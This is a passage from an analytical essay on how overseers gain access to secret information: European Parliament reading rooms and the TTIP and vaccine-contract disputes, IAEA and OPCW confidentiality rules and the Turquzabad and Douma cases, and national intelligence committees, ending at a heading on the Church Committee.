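| 2010, with the Commission (Annex II of their Framework Agreement) | Confidential information in every policy area | The President, committee chairs, the Bureau or the Conference of Presidents |
| 2014, with the Council | Classified information outside foreign and security policy | The same office-holders, and rapporteurs |

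The Bureau consists of the President and vice-presidents, and the Conference of Presidents consists of the President and the leaders of the political groups. A rapporteur is the member who drafts Parliament's position on a file. Parliament's own security rules apply inside its building.

### From request to reading

Under the 2014 agreement, an ordinary member must persuade one of these office-holders to write to the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the Council* (2012) contains the text the negotiators agreed. The Council may refuse to hand over a document unless a treaty or an EU law requires it to. Before the Council sends a document, it and the office-holder agree in writing who may read it, which can mean one rapporteur or a whole committee. If the information came from a state or another organisation,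 originator control applies and the Council also needs the supplier's written consent.

The vetting depends on the grade. The Council of the European Union's *Rules governing the treatment of confidential information by the European Parliament* (2013) reproduces the conditions that Parliament's Bureau adopted in April 2013:

| Grade | What a member needs |
|---|---|
| RESTRICTED | No clearance |
| CONFIDENTIAL | A clearance, or a signed "solemn declaration" not to disclose the contents |
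| SECRET | A clearance, or notice from a national authority that the member's office entitles them to access |
| TOP SECRET | The same as for SECRET, plus special arrangements with the institution that supplies the document |

If the national authority that vets a member gives a negative opinion, the member can ask Parliament's President to hear them, and the President can ask the authority to explain. But if the authority confirms its opinion, the President cannot grant access. A government's security service can therefore prevent one of its country's members from seeing a SECRET file, subject to any appeal national law allows.

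On the day of the reading, an official checks the member's name against the list of permitted readers. Normally one person reads at a time, with the official in the room. Phones, notes and photographs are forbidden. Before the member leaves, the official checks that the document is complete. Parliament's officials and the staff of political groups may also read documents if they need to know the contents and, for documents classified above RESTRICTED, hold a security clearance. Members' personal assistants and outside experts are not on the list of people who may enter.

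Afterwards, the member may not reveal the contents to anyone without access, and may use them only for the purpose for which the Council granted access. A committee can discuss papers up to CONFIDENTIAL behind closed doors, but the minutes may not mention the discussion. A member who breaks the rules risks parliamentary penalties and possibly legal action. A member who finds misconduct in a document can ask the originator to release the document but cannot overrule a refusal.

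### Access on paper and in practice

For years these agreements gave members less than their wording suggested. The 2002 agreement created a special committee, led by the chair of the foreign affairs committee, whose five members went to a secured room at the Council. For *Parliamentary Oversight of Security and Intelligence Agencies in the European Union* (2011), Wills, Vermeulen and colleagues interviewed people who knew how the special committee worked. It met about four times a year, often without any documents, and one interviewee described the meetings as "a coffee with Solana", after Javier Solana, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Some members took part without the required clearance, partly because some countries think it improper to vet legislators. The members could have asked about the Situation Centre, the EU's intelligence analysis unit, but did not treat it as a priority.

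The 2002 agreement also left out the RESTRICTED grade, which most classified documents carried, according to Statewatch's *European Parliament settles for limited access to documents*. Parliament and the Council have been trying to replace the agreement since 2012. The member states suspended the talks in 2014 to see how well Parliament protected secrets under the newer agreement, and resumed them in 2019. In September 2023 the Council's presidency still called the 2002 text outdated in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Arrangement between the European Parliament, the Council and the High Representative* (2023). In the published version of the note, the Council deleted everything after the account of July 2021, when Parliament sent its negotiating position.

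Under the 2014 interinstitutional agreement, the Council would share classified documents only once it was satisfied that Parliament protected them as well as it did. When the agreement took effect in April 2014, the Council was satisfied only for RESTRICTED documents, on paper, in Brussels. Its security experts visited Parliament again in October 2015, and in May 2016 officials asked ministers to add CONFIDENTIAL and SECRET papers, according to the Council of the European Union's *Determination of equivalence pursuant to Article 8(3) of the Interinstitutional Agreement* (2016). For at least two years, cleared members could not read Council documents of those two grades in Parliament under the agreement. It was reasonable to check Parliament's security first, but this let the Council decide when the institution scrutinising it was ready to receive its documents.

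Access to the Commission's documents is broader. Wills and colleagues called the 2010 annex the most comprehensive arrangement of its kind that Parliament had obtained from any EU body. Parliament has since approved a revised Framework Agreement, which keeps an annex on confidential information and requires the Commission to inform Parliament about non-binding international agreements as well as treaties (European Parliament, *Report on the revision of the Framework Agreement*, 2026). This requirement might cover side arrangements like the "technical modalities" on bank data, which Parliament never saw, if the Commission accepts that they count as agreements.

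### The trade talks with the United States

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in July 2013. Parliament would have had to consent to the final treaty, so members had a strong claim to see the drafts. At first only a small group, mostly from the trade committee, could read the EU's confidential papers. In November 2014 Cecilia Malmström, the new trade commissioner, promised to open the reading room to all members, and in January 2015 the Commission began publishing many of the EU's own proposals.

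The consolidated texts, which set the European and American wording side by side, were still restricted because the United States did not want them to circulate. For a time, government officials in EU countries could read them only at American embassies. Norbert Lammert, the president of the German Bundestag, warned in October 2015 that his parliament might refuse to ratify a treaty negotiated in this way. In December 2015 the Commission agreed to show the consolidated texts to every member of the European Parliament. On 1 February 2016 the German economics ministry opened a reading room for members of the Bundestag.

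Molly Scott Cato, a British Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in *The Guardian* in February 2015 that she had signed about 14 pages of conditions and locked away her belongings to read the papers. She could not discuss the details and said only that the papers had not persuaded her that the deal would benefit British people. A year later, Katja Kipping, then co-leader of Germany's Left party, had two hours in the Berlin room to read about 300 pages of legal English. Readers there could take handwritten notes but could not copy passages word for word.

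On 2 May 2016 Greenpeace Netherlands published 248 pages of the consolidated TTIP text. Voters could now see the American positions, which the EU's own publications had left out. Trade Commissioner Cecilia Malmström called the resulting alarm "a storm in a teacup" because the drafts showed opening positions, not results. Greenpeace retyped the pages to protect its unnamed source. It seems unlikely that a visitor to a reading room could have taken that much text out, so the source probably had a copy.

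After the leak, a journalist could quote the draft at once, but a member who had signed a declaration was formally still bound by it, since publication by a third party does not declassify a document. The revised Framework Agreement addresses part of this problem. If an internal Commission document that Parliament has not received circulates outside the institutions, Parliament's President may request it and pass it to any member who asks.

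### The vaccine contracts

In 2020 and 2021 the European Commission negotiated contracts for COVID-19 vaccines on behalf of the member states. It at first refused to publish them because the manufacturers objected. In January 2021 it let members of the European Parliament who had signed a confidentiality undertaking read its contract with the German company CureVac in a reading room, for less than an hour at a time. The copy had passages blacked out, and members complained that they could not see the price per dose or the full terms on liability.

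Two leaks of confidential vaccine information came from the executive rather than from legislators. In December 2020, a Belgian minister, Eva De Bleeker, posted the prices of six vaccines on Twitter. When the Commission published a redacted version of its AstraZeneca contract in late January 2021, readers found some of the hidden text in the file's bookmarks.

Five Green members, including Margrete Auken of Denmark, then requested the contracts under the EU's public access law. Any citizen has this right, and unlike reading room access, it gave the members a decision they could easily challenge in court. The Commission released only redacted versions, and the members sued. A group of private individuals brought a parallel case.

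On 17 July 2024 the EU's General Court ruled partly in their favour in both cases. It made three main findings:

- The contracts provided for states to reimburse manufacturers for certain damages they had to pay. The Commission had not shown that fuller access to these clauses would actually harm the companies' commercial interests.
- The officials who negotiated the contracts had signed declarations that they had no conflicts of interest. The Commission had removed their names, and the judges held that it had not properly weighed the public interest in checking those declarations against the officials' privacy.
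- The Commission could keep some other commercial terms secret, including some on intellectual property and delivery schedules.

The judgment annulled parts of the Commission's decisions but did not itself make the clauses public. It came three and a half years after members first saw the CureVac contract, by which time the doses had long since been bought and used. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice.

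In a related ruling in May 2025, the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to give *The New York Times* text messages between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer, which were not in any reading room. The Commission had said that it did not hold the messages, but the court found that it had not explained this credibly. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that the Commission had also given it none of the information it requested about the preliminary negotiations with Pfizer for the EU's largest vaccine contract.

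### What members gain and what they give up

A member who is not a lawyer may not know whether a contract's indemnity clause is unusual, and the people who could tell them are not in the reading room. Without notes, members cannot easily compare a new draft with an earlier one. An expert on a political group's staff may have access, but smaller groups have fewer experts, and each expert needs a security clearance to read documents classified above RESTRICTED.

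Reading documents in a secure room limits what a member can say afterwards. Before entering, members can repeat rumours, quote leaks and draw their own conclusions. Once they have been inside, they have to remember which facts came from the room, and it is safest to say little. Scott Cato could publish her opinion of the TTIP papers but not the passages that had led her to it. Readers who already distrusted the treaty could take her word for it, but others had no reason to. A trade official who had seen the same papers could contradict her with equal authority.

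A reasonable defence of reading rooms is that negotiators who know members will read the draft, and later vote on the treaty, may drop terms that Parliament would reject. If so, access works even when no reader speaks publicly. The effect would be hard to observe, because the evidence would be clauses that nobody proposed.

The limited evidence mostly suggests that Parliament gains influence by voting on agreements rather than by reading classified documents. In February 2010 it rejected an interim agreement on sending bank data to the United States. According to Wills and colleagues, Parliament's President complained that the Council had given members one week to approve the text before it was due to take effect. The refusal led the EU to negotiate a second agreement on better terms, which gave Europol the job of checking American requests. The Council also responded to the controversy by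 proposing an agreement that gave Parliament better access to the classified parts of treaties.

TTIP followed a similar pattern. The EU's largest change of position was on the private tribunals in which foreign investors could sue governments. In 2015 the Commission proposed replacing them with a permanent court with public judges, after a consultation that drew about 150,000 replies, most of them hostile, and a parliamentary resolution that July. The consultation and resolution were both public, and the Commission had not yet opened the consolidated texts to all members of the Parliament. The few members who had read confidential papers may have argued better as a result, but campaigners had already made the issue well known.

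The vaccine contracts are a harder test of the defence of reading rooms, since the Commission signed the CureVac contract before any member read it, and nothing they noticed could change it. Their reading might have affected later contracts, but the *Financial Times* reported in August 2021 that Pfizer's price had risen from €15.50 to €19.50 a dose in the new contract. Access had no visible effect, but demand for that vaccine had grown in the meantime, so the rise does not show that access was useless.

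Rosén (2015), however, argues that in the two years of negotiation before the 2002 agreement, the Council accepted Parliament's case that it had a right to sensitive documents, although Parliament had little formal power over defence. A parliament can therefore win access by argument, without a veto. But the access Parliament won was to the briefings over coffee with Solana, and it had much less to threaten if those briefings were thin.

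On this evidence, reading rooms work best when members read the documents before a decision on which they have a vote, because they can then act on what they read without revealing it. The rooms are a poor way to examine past conduct, because an overseer's main power there is usually to tell others what they found.

### Spyware on an overseer's phone

Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist, sat on the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware (PEGA, 2022–2023). In July 2026 the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group, reported in *Espionage Against the European Parliament* that someone had used Pegasus to hack his phone while he was a member. It said the attackers could have had access to confidential documents and the committee's deliberations.

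*EU lawmaker who investigated Pegasus Spyware was also hacked, researchers say* (The Pioneer, 2026) reports that Kouloglou was hacked at least three times between October 2022 and March 2023. *L'eurodéputé qui enquêtait sur Pegasus était lui-même espionné par Pegasus* (Clubic, 2026) counts two infections, both at decisive moments in the inquiry. According to *Ausschussmitglied mehrfach mit Pegasus-Software infiziert* (Baack, 2026), he had not clicked on a misleading link, so ordinary caution would not have protected him.

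The Citizen Lab could not identify the attacker. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus, says it sells only to government agencies. If that is true, a government, or someone using a government's system, spied on a legislator who was investigating governments' use of spyware. The finding does not show which documents, if any, the attacker took.

In 2022 Parliament's technicians found an attempt to infect the phone of another Greek member, Nikos Androulakis, with a different spyware product. In February 2024 Parliament asked members of its security and defence subcommittee to have their phones checked after finding traces of spyware on two devices.

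The reading-room rules would have helped only a little. Members must leave their phones outside, so the spyware could not have photographed the documents. But members do most of their oversight work elsewhere, when they write to colleagues, arrange to meet sources or draft questions. An attacker who reads those messages and drafts learns what members suspect and who is helping them. This seriously endangers an inquiry into secret conduct, because witnesses who fear exposure may not come forward.

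This case gives some support to states that see every extra reader as another possible leak. But it suggests protecting overseers better, with regular checks of their devices and separate equipment for sensitive work, since keeping them uninformed would reward whoever attacked them. Popa (2026) wrote in *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* that campaigners called on the European Commission to act after the report. Clubic noted that the EU had still not applied the committee's recommendations three years after the committee finished its work.

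### The stalled common rules

The European Commission's 2022 proposal for common information-security rules, which the Council was still redrafting in September 2026, covers both classified and non-classified information. A common standard might have made it easier for Parliament to receive documents, since the Council would have had less reason to compare two rulebooks before sharing documents at each classification level. It would not have changed who may request documents or weakened the supplier's power to veto their release.

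A companion proposal on the institutions' cybersecurity, which the Commission presented on the same day, moved faster and became law in December 2023.

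## What nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors may report, and to whom

International weapons inspectors gather secrets themselves, by entering plants, taking samples and checking records, whereas legislators in a reading room see only what another institution has written down. The inspectors must then tell governments whether a country has broken a treaty without revealing everything they learned. The IAEA does this for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) for chemical weapons. Both oversee states, and both base their conclusions on evidence that hardly anyone outside can examine.

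### The IAEA's duty of secrecy

Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute bars the Director General, who heads the agency, and the staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information that they learn through their work. They may still report their findings to others within the agency.

States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons also sign safeguards agreements, most of which follow a model known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 5 of the model, the agency may not publish information it obtains through safeguards or pass it to any state, organisation or person. There are two exceptions:

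- The agency may give specific information to its Board of Governors, on which 35 states sit, and to staff who need it for safeguards, but only to the extent necessary.
- The agency may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules for handling secrets, conditions for staff and procedures for alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically.

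Iran quoted these rules at length in a complaint that the agency circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). According to the complaint, the rules the Board endorsed in 1997 let a state ask the agency to classify a document as safeguards confidential and bar the agency from declassifying it without that state's consent. This gives the state under inspection originator control over the document.

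A state can also keep some documents on its own premises. Iran's agreement, for example, lets it ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information there. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar procedure for American companies that do not want to physically send their information to the agency.

### Which documents the public can read

| Material | Who receives it | What the public can read |
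|---|---|---|
| Measurements, samples and inspectors' notes | Agency staff who need them | Nothing |
| Quarterly report on Iran | Member states and, in parallel, the UN Security Council | The text, if the Board releases it |
| Yearly Safeguards Implementation Report | Member states | A statement of conclusions, with background and a summary |
| Board resolution | Member states | The text, if the Board releases it |
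| Practical arrangements with a state | The agency and that state | Usually nothing |
| A state's own letter | Member states | The text, if the state asks for publication |

The published statement from the Safeguards Implementation Report groups countries by the agency's conclusion about them. For one group, the agency concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For many other countries, it concludes this only for the material they declared. Readers can see a country's group but not the inspection results and problems behind it, which appear only in the unpublished full report.

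The Board can release more, and sometimes does so indirectly. In June 2026 it published a resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which cited the full report for 2025. The public learned from the resolution that the agency could not draw any conclusion about the nuclear material Iran had previously declared.

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who informs the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must report this to all member states, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

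### The uranium particles at Turquzabad

In September 2018 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Israeli agents had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive earlier that year. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad in 2019.

Inspectors take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with small cotton cloths. The agency's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, codes each sample and sends portions to laboratories in several member states without telling them where it came from. Analysts pick out single particles, often about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure their uranium isotopes. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Analysts can also tell when people have processed the uranium, which inspectors then describe as "anthropogenic" in origin.

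The Turquzabad samples contained uranium particles, as diplomats told reporters in September 2019. Two months later, the Director General told the Board that uranium had been found at an undeclared location, but did not name it. In 2020, inspectors found more particles at two other undeclared sites, Varamin and "Marivan" (IAEA, 2025). They did not sample a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had cleared and levelled it.

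Uranium particles alone are seldom conclusive. In 2005 the agency judged that most of the highly enriched uranium particles it had found earlier in Iran had probably arrived on imported centrifuge parts, as Iran had said. The agency therefore asked Iran to explain the particles found at Turquzabad, and the Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 calling on Iran to cooperate. In the last, the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment.

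The Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency sent member states its assessment, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that from 2009 to 2018 Iran had stored undeclared nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, left over from a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran then removed the items, and the agency does not know where they went. Some particles contained uranium enriched up to 19%, and the agency had "no assessment regarding the source", according to Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Tehran government.

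The assessment was restricted, but its contents soon became public. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group in Washington, analysed the 22-page document and urged the Board to refer Iran to the Security Council. In a rebuttal sent on 3 June, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran blamed sabotage for the contamination and disputed the evidence.

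The Board met behind closed doors on 12 June. Diplomats told reporters that 19 members voted for the resolution, 3 voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) and 11 abstained, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. In the resolution, which has the same title as the IAEA's assessment, the Board found Iran in non-compliance. It also decided to publish the resolution and the Director General's reports on the matter, so anyone could read the agency's reasoning nearly six years after the first press stories.

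Iran argues that the agency needs its consent to publish, and the wording of its agreement gives it a reasonable case. The relevant paragraph permits the agency to publish only summarised information, and only if the state concerned agrees. The assessment went well beyond a summary. The Board's best answer is that Article XII.C requires it to report non-compliance to the whole UN membership, and it could hardly do that while keeping the grounds secret. However, it published the grounds long before it made that report.

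Iran's claim that sabotage caused the contamination is harder to judge. A saboteur would have had to contaminate several places, and sabotage would not explain why Iran emptied the warehouse. But the sampling records and laboratory results remain confidential, so outsiders can test only whether the published reasoning is consistent.

### Access and reporting since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined the bombing. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors (IAEA, 2025), and on 2 July an Iranian law suspended cooperation. In September Rafael Grossi, the Director General, signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. He told the Board that it was "not a public one" and described it only in general terms (IAEA, 2025). By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. When the Board passed another resolution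 that month, Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

The war resumed on 28 February 2026. Between the Board's June and September meetings, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States then asked the Board to make its overdue report to the UN. In a statement published as the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they said the Board had put off this duty at successive meetings to give Iran time. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Inspectors had reported to the Board fifteen months earlier. Their duty to report ends there, and governments decide what happens next.

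IAEA inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September 2026, their only inspection in Iran that quarter. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that they had still not seen the bombed sites. They could not account for Iran's highly enriched uranium, which the agency put at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% and would normally verify every month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the agency had also never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and did not know its exact location.

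Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American military threats. Its ambassador argued that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iranian state television's Press TV. The four Western powers replied that nothing technical prevented the inspectors' return.

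The agency can still report that it does not know. But after long gaps in access, even renewed access may not restore continuity of knowledge, the inspectors' term for an unbroken record of where material has been. Europol's missing logs present a similar problem.

### Iran's accusations

Iran accuses the agency of leaking, and of helping hostile intelligence services.

The agency's confidential reports have leaked to the press. The Associated Press quoted the report of 13 November 2026 on the day the agency circulated it. Iran complained as early as 2005 that Western media obtained such reports before the Board met, and it asked the agency to consider the danger of armed attacks on its nuclear facilities.

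In its 2021 letter, Iran blamed GovAtom, the restricted website through which member states receive reports. Iran said the site had more than 1,000 users, including people who had left their diplomatic missions. It wanted the agency to send reports only to Board members, remove most of the detail and publish nothing without Iran's consent. It also wanted an investigation of Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards.

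So many people read the reports that a leak is little evidence that agency staff were responsible. Governments that want to press Iran have a motive to pass on a critical report, and limiting circulation to the Board would not stop them, since the United States and its European allies sit on it. The agency has usually answered that it takes confidentiality seriously. Yukiya Amano, then Director General, told Iranian lawmakers in 2015 that the agency had a regime to protect information and would adhere to it, according to Tasnim's *IAEA Not to Disclose Confidential Information, Amano Says in Iran*.

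The intelligence accusation intensified after the 2025 strikes, when some Iranian officials and newspapers portrayed Grossi as an agent of Israel, which he denied. There is no public proof that the agency gave Israel targets or scientists' names, and Israel had its own sources in Iran, as the archive theft showed.

The fear that inspectors' information will reach foreign intelligence services has a precedent. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that their intelligence officers had worked under cover on the UN teams inspecting Iraq's weapons. The IAEA openly receives intelligence from governments, but Iran cannot confirm that no information leaves the agency. In November 2026 Iran wrote to the agency about a new American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its activities confidential.

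### Who checks the inspectors

The Board is the agency's main overseer. Its members read the Director General's reports, can question officials at technical briefings, and approve the safeguards budget. Some have intelligence services that can compare the agency's findings with their own. But members also have their own interests, and votes on Iran closely follow alliances. The Board also has no inspectors of its own to repeat a measurement.

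An external auditor, usually a member state's national audit office, examines the agency's accounts and management. It can assess whether the safeguards department spends money well, but it does not judge technical findings, such as whether a particle came from a centrifuge. The Director General appoints the experts on the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, which advises on methods. The group does not routinely publish its advice, and it does not hear appeals from states or dissenting inspectors.

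Outsiders cannot fill the gap by redoing the calculations. For a declared plant, inspectors work out the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 40, ships 30 and ends with 108, two kilograms are missing, and inspectors must decide whether measurement errors could explain the gap. To check their decision, an outsider would need all four figures and the uncertainty of each, which paragraph 5 keeps confidential. In its 2025 resolution, the Board noted a similar unexplained shortfall from uranium metal experiments at an Iranian laboratory between 1995 and 2000. A judgment about undeclared sites is even harder to repeat, because it combines samples with satellite images, interviews and intelligence from governments.

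The International Atomic Energy Agency's findings can sometimes be checked, but only years later and where someone has gained free access to the country. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq. In March 2003 it told the Security Council that it had found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and American investigators reached the same conclusion after the invasion. Its record is mixed, but has improved since it gained wider rights and began to use more kinds of evidence.

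### Secrecy rules at the chemical weapons body

The OPCW has more detailed rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, every job description at its secretariat specifies what confidential information the employee may see. Inspectors may not disclose secrets, even after they leave. The organisation may publish general information on how states carry out the convention, in line with decisions by its member states. It may publish other information if the state concerned expressly consents.

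If a member state alleges a breach, the Director-General must promptly investigate and must discipline staff who broke the rules. The member states appoint a Confidentiality Commission, which considers disputes over breaches that involve both a state and the organisation. In its 2021 letter, Iran proposed a similar commission for the IAEA.

The arrangement protects states from indiscreet inspectors but does much less for an inspector who believes a report is wrong, because the Commission does not hear scientific disagreements.

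### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. Western governments blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian air force and bombed Syrian sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. Syria and Russia said opponents of the government had staged the incident.

The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission had no mandate to identify who was responsible for an attack. In March 2019 it reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two yellow gas cylinders lay at the scene, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed in an upper-floor flat.

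That May, a group of British academics published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. Henderson had compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the buildings and thought someone had more probably placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft. Later leaks, many through WikiLeaks, included a June 2018 email in which another inspector complained that managers had distorted a draft. The inspector wrote that some of the chlorine-containing chemicals were present at only a few parts per billion, and that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine exposure well.

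Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, ordered an inquiry into the leaks. The inquiry found in February 2020 that both men, by then former staff, had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias said they were not whistleblowers and had acted on incomplete information. According to the OPCW, Henderson was not a member of the mission and wrote his assessment without authorisation, while the other inspector left before the mission had done most of its analysis. The men's supporters rejected this account, pointing out that Henderson had visited the site and that the other inspector had helped to draft the first report.

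The inquiry investigated who had broken the secrecy rules. It did not rule on the engineering or the toxicology, so it could not settle the doubts that had made the leaks important. A group that included José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, asked for the dissenting inspectors to be heard.

The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which member states had created to identify who carried out attacks, gave the fullest answer in January 2023. It examined 70 samples and 66 witness statements, modelled how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread, and tested the alternative explanations from Syria and others. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it could name. Russia and Syria rejected the finding and the team's right to make it.

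The evidence favours the team's conclusion over Henderson's. The team drew on several independent kinds of evidence, while Henderson relied mainly on the physics of impact. Forensic Architecture, a London research group, had already built a digital model with *The New York Times* from public footage, and it also pointed to a drop from the air. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told journalists that officials had pressured them to deny the attack. But the 2023 team was part of the OPCW, so its investigation was not an outside review, and much of its raw data is still closed.

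Residents had filmed the scene at Douma, so outsiders could test part of the finding in a way that nobody could at Turquzabad. If the OPCW had published the objections in 2019 with its reasons for rejecting them, readers could have followed the argument in one place without needing a leak.

### Would wider publication silence states?

The Board could publish the country findings in the Safeguards Implementation Report, release every quarterly report after a fixed delay, or add laboratory results and dissenting opinions. The case for publishing more is strongest where reports leak anyway, because the governments and journalists who have a report can describe it first, while the country under suspicion answers a text that most people cannot read.

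Opponents of wider publication argue that it would lead states to disclose less to inspectors. Much of what states tell inspectors is voluntary in practice, and the theory that secrecy encourages states to share intelligence on others also applies to their own secrets. Iran has repeatedly responded to pressure by withdrawing cooperation, most clearly when it cancelled the Cairo agreement. But it was reacting to a hostile resolution rather than to publication, and its territory had already been attacked, so the episode does not show what effect publication alone would have.

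Syria, by contrast, made a further disclosure after the inspectors' finding became public. The IAEA took samples there in 2024 and showed Syrian officials the results in June 2025. The new president gave inspectors unrestricted access, and Grossi reported uranium particles to the Board that September, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*. In July 2026 Syria told the agency that it had discovered several tons of undeclared nuclear material, which Damascus called a legacy of the Assad years, according to Arms Control Today's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*. Such admissions are easier for a government that can blame its predecessor. Syria's letter to the agency remains unpublished.

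Some of the details that Iran wants kept secret should be. The IAEA's June report (2026) notes that since November 2025 the Board has asked for reports that give the locations, quantities and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium. Inspectors need this information, but it would also help an air force plan another strike. The Board could withhold locations and plant designs while publishing the conclusion, the method, the uncertainty and any dissent. It could also show the text to the state concerned first, as Grossi did with Syria's sampling results, without giving that state a veto.

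## Legislative committees cleared to see intelligence secrets

The states on the IAEA's Board can question inspectors, but the Board has no staff of its own to go through the evidence. Several national parliaments have gone further with their intelligence services. They let a small group read secret files with the help of vetted staff, and rely on it to tell everyone else whether the services behave properly. Wills and colleagues compared intelligence oversight bodies for the European Parliament in 2011 and found that most of the parliamentary ones had five to fifteen members. Parliaments keep them small so that officials will speak freely and fewer people can leak.

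### How a cleared committee works

Parliaments usually choose committee members from their own ranks, which gives party leaders considerable influence. In the US House of Representatives, the Speaker appoints the intelligence committee, and in January 2023 Kevin McCarthy refused to seat two Democrats, Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell. In Germany, a candidate for the Parliamentary Oversight Panel needs the votes of a majority of all members of the Bundestag, so a small party needs votes from its rivals. Norway's parliament elects the members of the EOS (intelligence, surveillance and security) Committee, but sitting legislators cannot serve on it.

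In most of the countries that Wills and colleagues studied, elected members do not need a security clearance. An agency that vetted them would be investigating the private lives of the people who supervise it. The exceptions were mostly states with a recent authoritarian past, such as Estonia, Hungary and Poland. Staff almost always need a clearance. They do most of the reading because legislators also have constituents, debates and other committees to attend to.

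Committees get evidence from closed hearings, documents they request, and reports the government must send by law. Germany's government, for example, must report to the panel every six months on its surveillance measures. The two American committees can also issue subpoenas, orders to testify or hand over documents. Few committees in the EU have that power, and those that do seldom use it.

Before publishing a report, a committee sends its draft to the agencies, which mark the passages they want removed. The committee negotiates over these passages and publishes the remaining text. In Britain the prime minister makes the final decision on removals, though the British committee has said that no prime minister has removed text without its consent.

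| Committee | Members | Do members need clearance? | Main limit on evidence | Who settles a dispute over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate committee | 15 senators | No | President may confine some briefings to eight people | The full Senate, if the president objects |
| US House committee | Up to 25 representatives | No | The same | The full House, if the president objects |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | 9, from both Houses | No | A minister may refuse | The prime minister |
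| German Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Number set by each Bundestag | No | Government may protect sources and foreign partners' material | Two-thirds of the panel must back a public assessment, which may not reveal secrets |
| Norwegian EOS Committee | 7, none a sitting legislator | Yes, at the top grade | Special procedure for the most sensitive foreign intelligence files | The committee, after consulting the services on what is secret |

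Committees' control over intelligence spending varies as much as their access to secrets. The American committees write a yearly bill that authorises the agencies' spending, but separate appropriations committees release the funds. In Germany, a different confidential committee approves the services' budgets. The British committee can examine spending but cannot withhold funds.

### The Gang of Eight

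American law requires the president to keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". In extraordinary circumstances, however, the president may disclose a covert action, meaning a secret operation to influence events abroad, only to the Gang of Eight: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior Republican and Democrat on each committee. Since 2010 the president has had to give the other committee members a general description of the withheld information and reconsider the restriction within 180 days.

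The Bush administration briefed a similarly small circle on the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring, which was a surveillance programme rather than a covert action. After a briefing in July 2003, Jay Rockefeller, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he could not show the matter to a typist. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He put a copy of the letter in a safe. The programme stayed secret for more than two more years.

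Briefing eight people lets an administration say that Congress knew, but it is closer to notification than to oversight. The eight have no staff, documents or colleagues to consult, so they can do little with the information except object in private.

### The Church Committee

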